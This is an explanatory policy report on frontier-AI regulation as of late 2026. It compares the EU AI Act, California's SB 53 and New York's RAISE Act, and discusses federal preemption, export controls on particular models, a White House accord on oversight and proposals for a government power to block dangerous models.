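By December 2026 the European Union and California had laws in force on the risks of frontier models, and New York's was about to take effect. Their main requirements are:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Large developers, on similar criteria to California's |
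| Main duties | Test models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models and report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents |
| Outside testing or audit | Outside evaluators under the code of practice, with exceptions | Not compulsory, though large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Not compulsory |
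| In force | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission since 2 August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million for each violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

A company with annual revenue of $40 billion could face a European fine of $1.2 billion, 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation. It might pay California's penalty without much difficulty, so the damage to its reputation would probably matter more.

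#### The European Union

The AI Act sets general duties, and the code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet them. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it is doing so.

The code comes closer to a duty to pause than the American state laws do. Signatories decide in advance what level of systemic risk they will accept, and promise not to proceed if a model exceeds it. Anthropic signed the code, so in Europe it still makes a version of the promise that it removed from its own policy. The promise is weaker than it may seem because the company sets the level itself, but a regulator can question the company's reasoning.

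Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one they have already assessed or they have searched for a qualified evaluator without success. They send their framework and Model Reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, but the public may see only summaries.

Even a legal duty can leave a company much room for interpretation. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act's reporting duty depends heavily on one definition of uncertain scope. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages, and has not said whether it reported the Medicare breach to the AI Office. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, and argues for a reading of the definition that better fits the law's purpose.

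#### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, makes company policy partly enforceable. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If it breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about its compliance, the attorney general can seek a penalty. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of its models.

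The law doesn't prescribe how safe a model has to be, and a developer can rewrite its framework. If it makes a material change, such as relaxing a rule, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It remains bound by the old rule until it makes the change.

Companies can limit this effect by writing a separate document for the law. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI has its Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework. thezvi complains that Anthropic has made one submission for the law and another "for real". The state probably can't use SB 53 to enforce promises that a company leaves out of the legal document.

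There is a reasonable case for keeping enforceable commitments and voluntary goals in separate documents. A company that faced a penalty for missing any safety goal might publish only goals it was certain to meet. A voluntary policy lets it set more ambitious goals, but readers need to know which document contains a promise before they rely on it.

Two other California bills proposed a larger role for outside reviewers. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI systems. A certified developer could have used its certificate as a defense in some lawsuits over injuries or damaged property. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025.

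The certificate in SB 813 would have given developers a strong reason to submit to review. But if a certifier made a mistake, an injured person might have been unable to recover damages from the developer. In a passage of his November essay that thezvi quotes, Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from liability for harm it causes through a lack of reasonable care.

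#### New York and Illinois

The New York legislature's first version of the RAISE Act, passed in June 2025, went further than California's law. It would have barred a developer from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban, lowered the penalties and brought the law closer to California's. The amended law also creates a state office to oversee large developers.

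The ban would have let a court judge more than whether a company had followed its own policy. It would also have required the court to decide what risk from an AI model is unreasonable, which developers disagree about. Illinois has also passed a bill, SB 315, which includes a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

#### Federal pressure on state laws

The state laws may not last in their present form. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order directing the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that the president has no authority to cancel a state's law this way.

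Pressure can change a law without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it. According to EPIC, the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. The 2024 Act dealt with ordinary uses of AI, not specifically with frontier models, but the case is still relevant to other states.

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would apply much of the California and New York approach nationally, to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would also have stopped states from adding new requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

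Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan published a revised outline of the bill on 19 November. Under that outline, the bill would not override state laws that are more protective. She had not released the full text, and someone would still have to decide which state laws qualify.

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, which may help the revised version. The states may still move faster than Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

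### Who can block or withdraw a model

The American laws in force mostly require reports and set penalties. An official who thinks a model is too dangerous to release needs authority from another source to block it.

| Authority | Power over a model | Whether it has used the power |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Restrict foreigners' access through export controls | Yes, against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |
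| European Commission | Require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Apparently not since its powers began in August 2026 |
| Italy's data protection authority | Stop a service from processing people's data unlawfully | Yes, against ChatGPT in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025 |
| California's attorney general, under SB 53 | Seek penalties, but not block a release | The Act gives no such power |

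#### The United States

President Trump had ruled out a licensing system under his own program only ten days before the order against Anthropic. His executive order of 2 June 2026, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary process for the most capable models. It works like this:

1. Officials use classified tests to measure a model's advanced cyber abilities.
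2. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer may choose together which partners get early access.

The order explicitly did not authorize a mandatory license or approval for releasing AI models. But this limit applied only to the section creating the voluntary process, so officials kept their powers under other laws. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

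An export control is a poor way to decide whether a model is safe. It restricts who may receive a technology, so in principle it would have left Americans free to use a model that officials considered dangerous. The department also didn't have to publish a technical finding or give Anthropic a hearing first.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the model's safeguards. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would stop almost all new releases, because no company can make safeguards that nobody will ever get past. Anthropic still supported giving government the power to block unsafe models, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

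Officials can also influence a release without issuing an order. DW reported that officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A developer can refuse such a request, but it may hesitate if it has just seen the government force a rival's model offline. These requests may reduce a real risk, but they leave less of a record than orders do for courts or the public to examine.

#### Europe

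The European Commission has the clearest power. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts, and require the developer to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can require the developer to restrict the model or take it off the European market. A developer that ignores these demands risks the fines in the table above.

These powers apply to models that companies place on the European market. They would probably do little about a model that a developer keeps inside its American offices, although the breach of Hugging Face showed that such a model can harm people elsewhere.

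In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in the country for about four weeks. OpenAI restored access after giving users more information and more control over their data. The case shows that a regulator with ordinary legal powers can make a large developer withdraw a product quickly. But the authority was enforcing privacy law and didn't have to judge whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

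### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes a one-page document that asks each company for four kinds of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking other systems
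- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of findings

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign the accord.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model, so each company can choose an auditor and agree on the methods with it. None of the accord's four items requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or to delay a release if they are bad. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves".

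OpenAI and Anthropic already had or had promised most of these arrangements, so the accord added little for them. It could matter more at a company with weaker oversight, such as xAI, whose 2025 framework relied on individual risk owners. An independent board committee there would be a real change if it had access to the evidence and was willing to oppose the chief executive.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and the document allows for governments to make these law later. Parts of the voluntary frameworks of 2023 similarly found their way into the laws of California and Europe. This process lets companies work out practical rules before legislators do, but it also gives them considerable influence over what those rules require.

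### Proposals for a government veto

Amodei wants government to be able to block dangerous AI models, a power that the accord leaves out. In June 2026, he argued that testing for cyber, biological and autonomy risks should be mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic proposed letting officials "block or deter" a release when the risk of a catastrophe is significant, but warned against giving regulators overly broad power.

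His November essay went further. Under its proposal, Mathur reports, regulators could block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases. Government agencies or outside organizations they license would test the models. The law would also bar developers from training or deploying models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The extension to internal use matters because several of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved models that the public couldn't use. It would be much harder to enforce than rules on releases, because a release is visible, whereas a regulator can learn about internal use only from the developer, its staff or someone with access inside the company. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators would help with this.

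Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's rewrite of its own policy rest on the same argument, that if careful companies fall behind when they act alone, only a rule that covers all of them can remove that disadvantage. Events in autumn 2026 lend this some support. While Anthropic was preparing to delay its next model, Google released four Gemini 4 models in about a month, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to the proposal. Google may have taken adequate care with all four, but it evidently saw no need to wait for Anthropic.

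As introduced, the FRONTIER Act had a narrower power of this kind, which thezvi describes in *AI #179 Part 2* as an emergency shutdown authority, with enforcement by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A shutdown power lets an official respond to a danger that has already appeared. Amodei's veto could also be used before a danger appears, so the official would have to act on predictions and would make more mistakes.

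#### Barriers to rivals

Many critics think such rules would mainly protect the companies that already lead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established developers could afford to comply, and that open-weight models might be hurt most. Freedom Bunker quotes a similar criticism of the November essay from Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, who expects companies with large legal departments to end up writing the rules.

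Existing thresholds address part of this objection. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that builds a product on someone else's model is usually far below that level. The objection is stronger for a new company that can afford to train one frontier model but has little spare money or staff. A mandatory three-month test would cost such a company more, relative to its size, than it would cost Google.

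Different rules in each state can also be a burden. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December panel at which Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA argued that inconsistent requirements hurt small businesses most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, replied that states have acted because Congress has not. He objected to a provision in the federal bill that would hold states back for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

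The American Conservative also questions who would do the testing. It notes that METR received some funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder, Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It puts Anthropic's payments to Accenture at $1 billion over five years. METR's criticism of Anthropic's reports is some evidence of its independence, but a law licensing evaluators would need stricter conflict-of-interest rules than either developer applies now.

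#### Arbitrary decisions

Le Pogam also objects that the regulator would become a single point of failure. An official might block a model for political reasons, or approve one as a favor. He complains that Amodei writes pages about how to keep AI under control but doesn't discuss the officials who would control it.

The order against Fable 5 makes this worry more than theoretical. Anthropic was already on poor terms with the administration, and officials had reportedly approved the model's release only days earlier. This doesn't prove that the order was retaliation, but the government couldn't easily show otherwise, because the letter gave no specific technical reason that outsiders could check.

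The same episode is also an argument for legislation, because the executive branch took a model offline even though it had no veto power designed for that purpose. A law could require written reasons, a time limit, equal treatment of similar models and a quick appeal. Anthropic could then have shown a judge its evidence that weaker models found the same flaws. After the restrictions ended, Anthropic called for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

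A full hearing takes time, but a model that is helping someone attack a hospital may need to be stopped at once. A legislature could let an official suspend a model for a few days and require independent confirmation to extend the suspension. Neither the export order nor the White House accord provides for this.

#### Weak technical capacity

A regulator also has to know when to use its power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a governance plan, published by OpenAI in June, that would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the government's main evaluator of frontier models. It argues that the duties OpenAI lists depend on prerequisites the plan doesn't mention. A law can require severe-risk evaluations and comparable reports immediately, but officials can't use them well until someone has built the means to carry out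 the evaluations and compare the reports.

Events in 2026 support this. The US government relied on Amazon's researchers for its evidence against Fable 5, Britain's AI Security Institute ran out of time with Astra, and METR was still uncertain about much of its evidence after 11 weeks of work on Anthropic.

The effect of poor tests is easy to underestimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator examines 20 models a year, of which one is dangerous. Its tests catch a dangerous model 90% of the time and wrongly flag a safe one 10% of the time. On average, it would block 0.9 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones each year:

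1 × 0.9 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.8

About two-thirds of the blocked models would be safe. If the regulator retested each blocked model using different methods with the same error rates, 81% of the models it still blocked would be dangerous, but it would miss 19% of dangerous models instead of 10%. The improvement also depends on the two tests making different mistakes, which is unlikely if both rely on the developer's data.

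Amodei proposes licensing private evaluators, who could supply some of the missing expertise, but the government would still need enough skilled staff to judge them. A determined company might also write reports that satisfy the rules without revealing much, and thezvi doubts that anyone could design risk-report requirements that Meta or xAI would find difficult to game.

Enforcement also depends on whether officials are willing to act. thezvi read the original FRONTIER Act as giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation no part in enforcement. On that reading, if the new under secretary took no interest, nobody else could have enforced the law, including the states whose own rules it displaced. Trahan's revised outline would reduce that risk by leaving stronger state laws in place, so a state could act under its own law if federal officials did nothing.
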